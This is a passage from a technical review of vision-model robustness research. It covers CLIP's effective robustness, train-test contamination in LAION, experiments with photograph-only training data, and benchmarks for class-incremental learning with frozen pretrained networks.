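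Fang and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment on YFCC-15M, a dataset known to make CLIP models more robust. It has about 15 million captioned Flickr images. They took a network that had learned from the images alone, by treating altered copies of a picture as a matching pair. They fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label and discarding the rest of the text. The fine-tuned model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust.

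Prompt wording at test time had little effect. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of class names and sentence templates, and some increased effective robustness, but only by as much as mixing in random guesses would have. Networks trained on ImageNet with several contrastive losses also showed little or no effective robustness. By elimination, the main cause was the choice of training images.

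This is strong evidence against captions as a direct cause, but weaker evidence about what makes one collection of images better than another. Fang and colleagues credit the greater diversity of web data, but they did not vary diversity alone. YFCC-15M may help because it covers more kinds of scene, or because it happens to contain pictures like those in the tests.

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues provide evidence for the second explanation in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022). They trained CLIP models on six sources, each with 5 to 15 million image-text pairs: YFCC, LAION, Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit, the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, and Conceptual Captions. All six gave the same line on ImageNet-V2 but different lines on the other tests. Shutterstock was best on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead on ImageNet-R.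 If diversity were a single quality that made models robust to everything, one would expect the same source to do best on every test.

Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on a mix of two sources had less effective robustness than models trained on the better source alone. Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION followed a line between those of the two sources. The same happened with all 30 million pairs, even though this set included every image from the better source. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

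Their explanation extends the two-class model. With suitable assumptions, the slope of the line is

slope = (s₂ × q₂) / (s₁ × q₁)

where s₁ and s₂ measure how similar the training data are to the ordinary and shifted tests, and q₁ and q₂ measure how clearly each test separates the classes. The number of training images and the details of the training algorithm cancel out. Adding data that resemble the shifted test makes the line steeper, and adding data that do not makes it flatter.

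The experiments used at most 30 million image-text pairs, while CLIP's training set had 400 million. Nguyen and colleagues argue that their results should carry over to that scale because small CLIP models follow the same line as large ones. Their argument is reasonable if the added data is of the same kind, but a larger collection may also have a different mix of pictures.

### The choice of reference test

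Describing CLIP as above the line assumes that ImageNet accuracy fairly measures its ordinary ability. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) objects that the ImageNet test set matches the training data of ImageNet-trained models but not that of CLIP. A model tends to score lower on a reference test that does not match its training data, so the line predicts a low score on the shifted test, which the model can beat without being robust in any useful sense.

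Shi and colleagues showed that which models appear more robust can depend on the reference test. With ImageNet as the reference, models trained on YFCC-15M appeared more robust on ImageNet-V2 than models trained on ImageNet. They then compared the same models on ImageNet-V2 using a reference test built from YFCC images, with labels taken from the captions, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust.

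Their remedy is to use a reference test for each training source and fit a plane instead of a line:

logit(β(x, y)) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests. To fit the plane they trained models on each source alone and on mixtures of both. The table gives average effective robustness, in percentage points, for models trained on ImageNet or on 15 million LAION pairs. The single line runs through all the models, including the mixtures, so the ImageNet models are not at zero.

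| Shifted test | ImageNet models, one reference | ImageNet models, two references | LAION models, one reference | LAION models, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | −1.21 | 0.05 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | −9.45 | −0.54 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | −7.63 | −0.72 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | −1.90 | 1.14 | 4.24 | 1.77 |

With two references, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. On ImageNet-R, r² rose from 0.216 to 0.982. Adding a second predictor can't worsen the fit to the models used in fitting, but it also helped with models that Shi and colleagues had downloaded and left out of the fit. For CLIP models that others had trained on LAION, average effective robustness over the four tests fell from 22.6 points to 1.3. Some of the advantage remained on ImageNet-R, where it fell from 39.8 points to 7.5.

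Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. The objection to a single reference is sound, but this conclusion depends on what the new reference test contains. LAION includes drawings, so a test set sampled from it should include some too. Accuracy on that test then partly measures how well a model recognises drawings, as ImageNet-R does, and subtracting the prediction removes some of that ability. The result near zero shows that LAION models do about as well on ImageNet-R as their accuracy on LAION-like data would suggest. They could still be much better at recognising drawings than ImageNet models are.

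The method also requires knowing what data each model was trained on. That excludes OpenAI's CLIP, whose training images are private, and makes AM-RADIOv2.5 hard to assess, since it learned from other networks that had their own training sets.

### Robustness and novelty

Effective robustness is calculated only from a network's scores, so it does not show whether the shift was new to the network. Suppose two networks are both 20 points above the line on ImageNet-R. One trained only on photographs and learned to recognise shapes well enough to identify an embroidered goldfish. The other trained on a million pictures of embroidery. Both have the same effective robustness, although only the first has generalised to an unfamiliar appearance.

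The theory behind the line has the same gap. A pre-trained model can leave the line because its training data contained information about the shift. In Nguyen and colleagues' formula, adding drawings to the training data steepens the line for ImageNet-R even if the model learns in the same way. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested this by controlling the styles in the training data, and CLIP's advantage largely disappeared when it was trained on a single domain. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that tests called out-of-distribution may no longer be so for models trained on web-scale data.

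Effective robustness is most informative about generalisation when the networks compared have the same, known training data. DeepAugment and AugMix, which add no drawings to the training data, together gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, so the gain must come from how the networks used ImageNet's photographs. DINOv3's lead over AM-RADIOv2.5 on ObjectNet is about as large, but it could come from better learning or from training on Instagram pictures that show, for example, chairs lying on their sides.

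## Test images and test styles inside the training data

Effective robustness does not show whether a model has already trained on a test's images or style. Finding out requires searching the training data for two kinds of contamination. Sample contamination is the presence of the test images themselves or near copies of them, as would be the case if LAION contained the ink drawing of a goldfish. Domain contamination is the presence of other images in the same style as the test. LAION would have this kind if it contained thousands of other ink drawings, even without the goldfish.

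### CLIP's search for copies

CLIP's developers searched its 400 million training pairs for copies of test images. They first compared images using CLIP's own features, but these mostly reflect what a picture shows. The features could be almost identical for two different footballs or two flowers of the same species, yet quite different for two copies of one picture of fur or stripes if different software had resized them. The developers therefore trained a separate network to detect copies. It learned to give similar features to an image and an automatically cropped, rotated, compressed or recoloured copy of it, and dissimilar features to different images.

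CLIP's developers applied this detector to 35 test datasets. For each one, they set a similarity threshold by inspecting the closest matches, then divided the images into those with a match in the training data and those without. Nine datasets had no matches. Most of these were synthetic or specialised, such as CLEVR, which consists of computer-generated shapes. ObjectNet also had none, which the developers attributed to its photographs being newer than CLIP's training data. Across all 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the average was 3.2%.

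To estimate how much the copies had inflated a score, the developers subtracted the accuracy on unmatched images from the accuracy on all images. This difference equals

inflation = share matched × (accuracy on matched − accuracy on unmatched)

At the median overlap of 2.2%, even a 20-point advantage on the matched images would add only 0.44 points to the overall score. The actual effect rarely exceeded 0.1 points. The largest was 0.6 points, on the bird species dataset Birdsnap, which had an overlap of 12.1%. Country211, where the task is to identify the country a photograph was taken in, had the most overlap, at 21.5%, but gained only 0.2 points. The captions of its matched images often didn't mention the place, so training on those images did little to help CLIP identify the country.

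This is good evidence that copies of test images did little to raise CLIP's overall scores, if the detector found most of them. The developers could not check how many it had missed among 400 million images. They also warned that matched and unmatched images can differ in other ways. In the video dataset Kinetics-700, for example, many of the matches were black frames between scenes, and CLIP's accuracy was about 20 points lower on the matched images.

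### Leaked images and easy images

OpenAI's training images are private, but anyone can search LAION. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) looked for images from several well-known tests in LAION-400M and smaller training sets in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*. They measured the cosine similarity of the images' CLIP features, counting a pair as identical at 0.98 or above and near-identical from 0.95. Near-identical pairs often show the same person or object in a different pose, so they are not always copies.

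These thresholds avoid false matches but miss many real ones. When the researchers tested copies they had rotated, cropped, recoloured or otherwise altered, the lower threshold caught only 16%. Even so, Ramos and colleagues found matches in LAION for 4.6% of the ImageNet test images and 10.7% of those from OpenImages, a large collection of Flickr photographs.

Ramos and colleagues then tested an open CLIP model trained on LAION, using zero-shot classification on ImageNet's validation photographs. The model correctly classified 67.65% of the 2,281 photographs that had a near-identical match in the training data, compared with 53.54% of those without one. Its accuracy on a random sample of the same size was 54.84%. The researchers concluded that models memorise near-identical images as well as identical ones. Removing the 2,281 photographs lowered overall accuracy by only 0.64 percentage points.

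The 14-point difference is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems, because the random sample matches the leaked set in size but not in difficulty. People may copy a clear portrait of a goldfish to dozens of websites, which makes it more likely to end up in the training data than a blurry snapshot of a crowded tank. The portrait would also be easier to classify, even for a model that had never trained on it.

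Suppose half of all goldfish photographs are clear and half are cluttered, and a model correctly classifies 80% of the clear ones and 40% of the cluttered ones. If clear photographs are four times as likely to be copied, they make up 80% of the copied ones. The model then scores 72% on copied photographs and 60% on all goldfish photographs, a gap of 12 points without any memorisation.

If the model had memorised particular pictures, exact copies in the training data should help at least as much as near ones, yet it scored only 60.15% on the 271 ImageNet photographs with an identical match. The margin of error on so few images is about six points either way, so this result is inconclusive. Exact copies did matter more when the model had to find the right caption for a photograph. It put the right caption first for 46% of photographs with an identical match and 36% of those without, while near-identical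 matches made a difference of only two points.

Conflicting labels provide better evidence that networks memorise pictures. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation photographs that also appear in ImageNet's training set, 778 of them with a different label there. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave the validation label for 29% of the 778, compared with 81% of the validation photographs that had no match in the training set. Some of the 778 are probably ambiguous, for example because they show two objects, but a network choosing at random between two reasonable labels would match the validation label about half the time. Training on these pictures therefore seems to have pulled the network towards their training labels. In this case leakage lowered the overall score by about 0.8 points.

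### Retraining without the closest matches

It is more reliable to train one model with the suspect images and another without them, then give both the same test. Easy test images are then equally easy for both models. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this for ImageNet and five of its variants.

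They had found that accuracy rose with similarity to the training data. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified about 35% of the ImageNet-Sketch images correctly when LAION had nothing similar, and up to 69% when it had a copy. Deleting only the copies would have left many pictures almost as close, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues used ImageNet as the standard. They wanted a version of LAION with no image closer to a test image than the closest image in ImageNet's training set. For each test image *t*, they removed a LAION image *x* whenever

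s(x, t) > max s(z, t), taken over all ImageNet training images z

where *s* is the cosine similarity between CLIP features. Suppose that the ImageNet image most like the ink goldfish is a photograph with a similarity of 0.6. A LAION drawing with a similarity of 0.8 is then removed, and one with 0.55 stays.

The researchers saved computing time by using LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M with most duplicates removed. They added ImageNet's training photographs, captioned "a photo of a [class name]", and trained a new CLIP model on each pruned collection. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent. The last column is for a single model trained after pruning for all six tests at once, which removed 12.4 million images, about 6% of the collection.

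| Test | Test images with a near copy in LAION-400M | Images removed for this test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After pruning for all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 297 of 30,000 | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 | 67.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 1,553 of 50,889 | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 5 of 7,500 | 139,000 | 23.3 | 23.0 | 22.2 |
| ObjectNet | 0 of 18,574 | 266,000 | 44.0 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

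Pruning lowered accuracy on the two rendition tests by 3.4 and 5.4 points and barely affected the others. The pruned model still got 44.8% of ImageNet-Sketch right, compared with about 14% expected from the trend for ImageNet-trained networks at the same ImageNet accuracy (68.3%). Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches are one factor but not the main one, and that CLIP learns features that generalise better because its training data is large and diverse.

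The experiment is strong evidence against copying as the main explanation. It finds matches using CLIP features, which CLIP's developers had considered unreliable for detecting copies, but a larger CLIP model ranked the similarities in much the same way. A more serious limitation is that pruning equalises only the distance to the closest training image, not the number of images nearby. After pruning for ImageNet-R, LAION still had 7.4 million images with more than 90% of the similarity needed for removal, compared with 121,000 in ImageNet.

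Researchers can also use similarity to a test to choose which training images to keep. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a model on only the 100 million LAION images most similar to the six tests. It averaged 50.7% on the tests, almost the same as a model trained on all of LAION-400M. A model trained on an equally large set, chosen only to avoid repetition, averaged 43.7%. Selecting training data by similarity could therefore raise benchmark scores considerably without including any test image.

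If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the method used by Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left sketches of other animals. CLIP might still have learned what dogs look like from photographs and how sketches depict animals from sketches of cats, so the researchers did not claim to have measured how it handles a style it has never seen. Ruling that out would have required removing every sketch, and they doubted that anyone could define the category well enough. It was unclear, for example, whether it should include tattoos or a small sketch on an object in a photograph.

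### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

The following year, several of the same researchers attempted this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images, and 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets, as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture. Pictures that kept fine detail, such as the scales of a fish, counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. Collages, pictures that were mostly text, and tattoos that showed much of the hand or back counted as ambiguous. One person labelled all 19,000 images, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. Two others later relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original for 93%.

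The team used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers that could sort the rest of LAION-200M. They chose one classifier to find photographs and another to find renditions, and set each to 98% precision on a validation set, meaning that 98% of the images it selected were of the right kind. Because this required rejecting doubtful cases, the photograph classifier found only 41% of the photographs in the validation set, and the rendition classifier found 35% of the renditions. The images selected from LAION-200M formed two datasets, LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. The other 64% went unused. On a separate test set the photograph classifier's precision was 95%, so LAION-Natural probably still contains some renditions or mixed images.

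At their ordinary settings, the classifiers give a more balanced estimate of LAION-200M, with 61% photographs, 14% renditions and 25% ambiguous images. By the same estimate, only 1.2% of ImageNet-1k's training images are renditions. Renditions, the style ImageNet-R tests, are therefore much more common in LAION-200M than in ImageNet-1k.

The test sets also mix styles. Of the 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the team labelled, 859 were renditions, 119 were ambiguous and 22 were photographs. A model trained only on photographs might do well on those 22 without generalising. The team therefore also used the strict classifiers to make cleaned versions of the tests, reducing ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

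### Training CLIP without renditions

The researchers trained a CLIP model from scratch on LAION-Natural and compared it with one trained on an equally large random sample of LAION-200M. They trained a third model on LAION-Natural with 13 million of its photographs replaced by renditions. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy in percent. The photographic tests include ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The rendition tests are ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets from DomainNet, which covers 345 classes in several styles, including clip art, paintings and quick doodles.

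| Training data, 57 million images each | Photographs | Renditions | Photographs, cleaned tests | Renditions, cleaned tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.88 | 21.98 | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million renditions | 37.28 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.62 | 40.66 | 36.99 | 39.58 |

The model trained on LAION-Natural, which contains no renditions, had an accuracy of 21.98% on renditions, compared with 40.66% for the model trained on a random sample. The two models were almost equally accurate on photographs. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the LAION-Natural model's accuracy was about 0.4 times the other model's. This ratio stayed about the same with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images.

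The random sample differs from LAION-Natural in both its renditions and its many ambiguous images. Adding 13 million renditions alone was enough to bring accuracy back to 40.48%, which suggests that the lack of renditions caused the drop. The added images came from the web at large and were not chosen to match any test.

The new classifiers showed that the collection pruned for all six tests in the 2023 experiment was still at least 6.4% renditions, or roughly 12 million images. Pruning had removed only about a quarter of the clear renditions in LAION-200M. The accuracy CLIP kept after pruning is therefore poor evidence that it can handle an unfamiliar style, since it had still trained on many renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues were right that CLIP doesn't depend on having trained on pictures very like the test images. Their explanation, that CLIP learned more general features from large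 and diverse data, is much less convincing for renditions, because training on 57 million varied photographs did not have that effect.

The researchers also looked for the best mixture of photographs and renditions, but their paper gives two different ranges. According to the text, the best overall accuracy comes from a ratio of renditions to photographs between 1:3 and 1:1, so photographs should be at least half of the total. The figure's caption gives a range from 1:1 to 3:1, which would make renditions at least half, so the two ranges overlap only at 1:1.

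### Learning a style from other objects

If CLIP can recognise a sketched dog after training on sketches of other things, it is combining a known object with a known style, which researchers call compositional generalisation. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using training sets they assembled themselves. In their main experiment, all the models trained on captioned ImageNet photographs and DomainNet photographs covering every class. The researchers varied which of DomainNet's other styles they added, and for which classes. They then tested the models on sketches from one group of classes, and the models had to choose the class of each sketch from all the DomainNet classes.

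| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of some of the wrong answer options | 28.1 |
| Other styles, and sketches of objects that are not answer options | 36.9 |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles helped models classify sketches even when the training data contained no DomainNet sketches. Adding sketches of unrelated objects closed about half of the remaining gap to a model trained on sketches of the tested classes. But adding sketches of some of the wrong answer options slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of a certain group of classes, the model may learn to assign all sketches to that group.

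Some styles did not carry over to other classes. Models trained on quick doodles of some classes recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those classes but only 1.7% of doodles of other classes. Kempf and colleagues found that these models processed doodles largely separately from other pictures, so training on photographs of an object did little to help them recognise doodles of it.

Kempf and colleagues propose that compositional generalisation explains why CLIP did so well after the 2023 pruning, though they say that further work would have to exclude other causes. If they are right, domain contamination differs from having the answers in advance. A model that recognises the ink goldfish after training on goldfish photographs and on ink drawings of other animals has still generalised, by combining a familiar object with a familiar style. This is easier than recognising an object in a style that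 was absent from training, which is what ImageNet-R was built to test.

### How far the result extends

All the CLIP models trained for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* have the same mid-sized design, and none trained on more than 57 million images. The researchers expect the result to hold at larger scales because it was stable from 4 million to 57 million images, a 14-fold range. Some open CLIP models trained on two billion images, about 35 times the largest number tested. A photograph collection of that size might teach a model something about drawings that a smaller one does not, but testing this would require building one that contains only photographs.

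CLIP's developers found almost nothing resembling MNIST, a classic dataset of handwritten digits, among the model's 400 million training pairs of images and text. Zero-shot CLIP read 88% of the digits correctly, less than a simple linear classifier trained on the raw pixels. The comparison is not quite fair, because that classifier learned from labelled digits, but 88% is low for such an easy task. The developers called it naive to hope that a large enough training set would make all data familiar.

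There is better evidence that the result doesn't depend on one design. Kempf and colleagues got consistent results with three types of image network and with another loss function, though on at most about 10 million training images. Fang and colleagues had earlier found that the training data affected robustness far more than the loss or the use of captions did. One of the networks they compared was first trained on images alone.

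The result is also uncertain because LAION-Natural leaves out most ambiguous images, such as photographs that include a logo, a mural or a printed T-shirt. These may help a model connect drawings with real objects. A web collection without standalone drawings would still contain many of them, so models trained on it might do better than 21.98%. The researchers also did not control which objects appear in LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition. A shortage of certain objects in LAION-Natural could have lowered some scores, but it is unlikely to have caused so large a drop, because accuracy on photographs was nearly equal.

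Some ability carries over from photographs to renditions. Guessing would be right at most 0.5% of the time on any of the seven rendition tests, so an average accuracy of 21.98% is far above chance, even if a few renditions were left in LAION-Natural. Models with more photographs in their training data also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

Because retraining CLIP from scratch is expensive, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried to remove a style from an existing model. They continued training it on ordinary captioned images while also training it not to distinguish DomainNet's pictures from random noise. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R was 52.7%, compared with 56.8% for a control model with the same extra training but no forced forgetting. Accuracy on ImageNet's photographs also fell, from 52.0% to 48.8%. The model had therefore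 lost some general ability, and the drop on ImageNet-R can't be attributed to the missing styles alone.

### ImageNet-R and ObjectNet

For a model trained on unfiltered web images, ImageNet-R mainly tests recognition of known objects in known styles. Perception Encoder's 96.5% measures that ability rather than generalisation from photographs to drawings. Removing the test images from the training data would not change this, because only about 1% of them have near copies in LAION and millions of other renditions would remain. Using ImageNet-R as intended requires a model trained only on photographs. LAION-Natural allows such training at a larger scale than ImageNet does.

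ImageNet-R's styles are effectively new to networks trained only on ImageNet-1k, because the few renditions in that dataset evidently don't help. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* compared ResNet-50 networks trained on a filtered, photographic part of ImageNet with others trained on random ImageNet samples of the same size, and found no substantial difference on any test. None of the studies measured the share of renditions in ImageNet-21k, but pre-training on it barely helped ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R.

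The same conclusion does not extend to ObjectNet, whose difficulty comes from viewpoints and surroundings. Searches found no copies of its photographs in LAION-400M or in CLIP's training data, and removing the 266,000 LAION images closest to them lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. That is good evidence against sample contamination, but none of these studies tested for domain contamination. LAION-Natural excludes drawings but keeps any photographs of toppled chairs that LAION contains, so a good ObjectNet score after training on it does not show that the viewpoints were new.

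Testing this would require a classifier that finds photographs taken from unusual angles or in unusual rooms, which are harder to define than drawings. A view from directly above is odd for a chair but normal for a plate. The only evidence so far is indirect. In scores that Mayilvahanan and colleagues list, a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M beat a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet-1k by 34 points on ImageNet-R but by only seven on ObjectNet. Hwang and colleagues found the same pattern with other networks. Both comparisons are limited because the networks differ in more than their training data.

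## Learning new classes in sequence: what frozen models already score

ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are meant to test networks that have already been trained, so they include no training images. Class-incremental learning needs both training and test images for every class, so continual-learning researchers divided the test sets to provide both.

The usual split of ImageNet-R has 24,000 training images, about 120 per class, and 6,000 test images. Zhou and colleagues added four more benchmarks in the paper that introduced the methods SimpleCIL and APER. They took 200 classes each from ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, 300 from OmniBenchmark, and ten from each of five VTAB datasets. This version of VTAB has only 1,796 training images, about 36 per class, and leaves out the structured tasks, such as counting objects.

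The division changes what ImageNet-R measures, because in the incremental version the network trains on about 120 renditions of goldfish before classifying any others.

ObjectNet's terms of use forbid adjusting a model's weights on its images, so fine-tuning a network on the dataset breaks them. Storing class averages, as SimpleCIL does, doesn't change the network but still sets the classifier's weights from ObjectNet images, so under a strict reading the terms forbid that too. Unless the dataset's makers gave separate permission, the incremental ObjectNet results below come from a prohibited use. The terms allow zero-shot tests and probes trained only on other images.

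Papers describe each sequence in the form "B-m Inc-n", where m is the number of classes in the first stage and n is the number added in each later stage. If m = 0, every stage has n classes. For example, "B0 Inc5" on ImageNet-R means 40 stages of five classes, and "B100 Inc5" on ObjectNet means a first stage of 100 classes followed by 20 stages of five.

After each stage b, the tester measures the accuracy A_b on test images from all the classes so far. With B stages in total, the two usual summaries are

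final accuracy = A_B

average accuracy = (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_B) / B

If a model scores 90%, 70% and 56% after the first, second and third stages, its final accuracy is 56% and its average accuracy is 72%. The average is usually higher because the model has fewer classes to choose from in the early stages.

### Classifying by class averages

SimpleCIL never trains the network. It runs the training images of each class through the frozen network and stores the average of their features. If φ(x) is the list of features for image x, and class i has K training images, the stored average is

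pᵢ = (1/K) × the sum of φ(x) over those K images

A test image then gets the label of the class whose average has the highest cosine similarity to its own features.

Suppose the network outputs only two features. Two goldfish drawings give (4, 1) and (2, 1), so the goldfish average is (3, 1). Two shark drawings give (1, 3) and (1, 5), so the shark average is (1, 4). A new goldfish drawing gives (4, 2). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 to the goldfish average and 0.65 to the shark average, so SimpleCIL labels it correctly. If a later stage adds clownfish, with an average of (2, 1), the drawing's similarity to that average is 1.00 and SimpleCIL mislabels it as a clownfish.

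The goldfish average did not change, so forgetting did not cause the mistake. SimpleCIL computes each class's average separately, so its final accuracy does not depend on the order of the classes or the number of stages. On ImageNet-R, its accuracy averaged 62.58% across stages and ended at 54.55%, even though its stored averages had not changed. Accuracy in class-incremental learning therefore falls partly because each new class adds another possible wrong answer.

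Zhou and colleagues compared SimpleCIL with methods that involve training, all starting from the same mid-sized vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Fine-tuning the whole network on each group of classes in turn gave a final accuracy of 10.79% on ImageNet-R. L2P and DualPrompt keep the network frozen and train prompts, which are extra lists of numbers fed in along with the image. SimpleCIL had a higher final accuracy than both on all seven benchmarks except ImageNet-R.

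### What adaptation adds

APER, first called ADAM, trains a copy of the network on the first group of classes only, usually by adding small trainable parts and leaving the original weights unchanged. One such part, an adapter, reduces the features at each layer to 16 numbers and expands them again. In a 12-layer network, this adds about 0.3 million weights to some 86 million. APER then freezes everything and joins the adapted network's features to those of the original, which turns 768 features into 1,536. From there it works like SimpleCIL, but averages all 1,536 features for each class.

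Adaptation stops after one stage because, if the network changed again, averages stored earlier would no longer match the features of new images. Those averages couldn't be recomputed, because the old training images would be gone. When Zhou and colleagues tried adapting for up to ten stages on CIFAR-100, one stage worked best.

The table gives final accuracy in percent from their main comparison, and the gain in percentage points.

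| Benchmark | Classes in first stage | Frozen (SimpleCIL) | APER with adapter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 81.26 | 85.15 | 3.89 |
| CUB-200 | 10 | 86.73 | 86.73 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet-R | 5 | 54.55 | 64.33 | 9.78 |
| ImageNet-A | 10 | 49.44 | 49.57 | 0.13 |
| ObjectNet | 10 | 53.59 | 55.24 | 1.65 |
| OmniBenchmark | 30 | 73.15 | 74.37 | 1.22 |
| VTAB | 10 | 84.38 | 84.35 | −0.03 |

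Only the ImageNet-R score rose much, after the network had trained on five of the dataset's 200 classes. The network could not have learned what the other 195 classes look like from those five, but it may have learned something about how renditions differ from photographs. That would fit the finding that CLIP models can generalize a style from their training data to objects they have not seen in that style.

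The gains do not increase with the supposed domain gap. CIFAR-100, one of the traditional benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues describe as close to ImageNet, gained more than any of the four benchmarks they added.

The lack of a gain on VTAB needs a different explanation. VTAB's five datasets arrive one after another, so the first stage covers only one of them, and adapting to its images may help little with the others. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that APER will have trouble when the domain changes during the sequence. The lack of a gain therefore doesn't prove that the frozen features couldn't be improved.

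APER outperforms SimpleCIL on all seven benchmarks only if one chooses the best of its five variants for each benchmark after seeing the results, although Zhou and colleagues say that it does so consistently. On CUB-200, the best variant's average accuracy is 92.21%, against 92.20% for SimpleCIL. A variant that rescales and shifts the features gained 2.04 points on ImageNet-A and 3.05 on ObjectNet but lost 2.46 on VTAB. Fine-tuning every weight in the first stage lowered the score by 5.25 points on ObjectNet and 8.12 on OmniBenchmark.

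The choice of first classes also matters. In *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024) averaged results over several class orders, with ten stages on most benchmarks. APER with prompts, one of the weaker APER variants, scored 54.3% on ImageNet-R, compared with 53.3% for plain class averages. On ImageNet-A it scored only 27.8%, compared with 45.3% for plain class averages.

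On ImageNet-A, with 100 classes in the first stage, adaptation improved APER's accuracy beyond any gain from having twice as many features. Zhou and colleagues tested this by joining the features of two pre-trained networks without adapting either. The combination had as many features as APER but was less accurate.

### Better features or a better classifier

Later methods such as EASE and RanPAC score higher still. EASE trains a new adapter at every stage and joins the features from all of them. Images of earlier classes are no longer available at that point, so EASE uses the similarity between old and new classes to estimate the earlier classes' average features under the new adapter. RanPAC adapts only in the first stage, as APER does, but uses a better classifier. It expands the features into a much longer list by random multiplication, then applies linear discriminant analysis, which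 accounts for features that vary together. Classifying by class averages alone doesn't account for this, which makes similar classes harder to separate.

Comparing each method with APER gives a rough idea of the value of more feature learning (EASE) and of a better classifier (RanPAC). The final accuracies come from the survey by Zhou and colleagues, and the brackets show the difference from APER's adapter variant.

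| Benchmark | EASE | RanPAC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 85.80 (+0.65) | 89.30 (+4.15) |
| CUB-200 | 86.81 (+0.08) | 89.40 (+2.67) |
| ImageNet-R | 70.58 (+6.25) | 68.75 (+4.42) |
| ImageNet-A | 55.04 (+5.67) | 52.86 (+3.49) |
| ObjectNet | 57.86 (+2.62) | 60.08 (+4.84) |
| OmniBenchmark | 74.85 (+0.48) | 79.55 (+5.18) |
| VTAB | 93.55 (+9.20) | 91.83 (+7.48) |

The better classifier helped on all seven datasets. Further feature learning helped a lot on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and VTAB, somewhat on ObjectNet, and hardly at all on the other three. On VTAB, RanPAC closed most of the gap between APER and EASE after adapting to a single dataset, so the features already contained much of what APER had missed.

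Thede and colleagues separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of changing the features more cleanly, by testing different classifiers on the same frozen features. Their method, OnlyPrompt, then adds a few trainable prompts, which change the features. The table gives final accuracy.

| Benchmark | Frozen, class averages | Frozen, linear classifier | OnlyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.7 | 83.1 | 87.0 |
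| ImageNet-R | 53.3 | 66.0 | 72.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 45.3 | 49.8 | 55.0 |
| ObjectNet | 51.2 | 55.1 | 61.4 |
| OmniBenchmark | 73.3 | 70.3 | 70.1 |
| CUB-200 | 85.1 | 74.6 | 81.4 |

On ImageNet-R, OnlyPrompt scored 18.8 points more than SimpleCIL, which classifies images using class averages, but 12.7 of those points could be gained without changing any features. SimpleCIL therefore underestimates what a frozen network can do, and a method can beat it without improving the network's features. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, however, most of the improvement came from changing the features.

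The linear classifier scored lower than class averages on OmniBenchmark and CUB-200, although it was better at telling apart classes within a single group. Thede and colleagues found that it favours recent classes, which lowers its accuracy when closely related classes, such as swans and ducks, arrive in different stages.

Without precautions, this bias can be extreme. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, trained an ordinary linear layer stage by stage on frozen features and ended with 17.72% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Classifying with class averages of the same features gave 83.70%. When the training data contain only new classes, training lowers the scores of all the absent ones. Thede and colleagues leave the absent classes out of the calculation during training, which probably explains most of the difference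 between that 17.72% and their own 83.1%.

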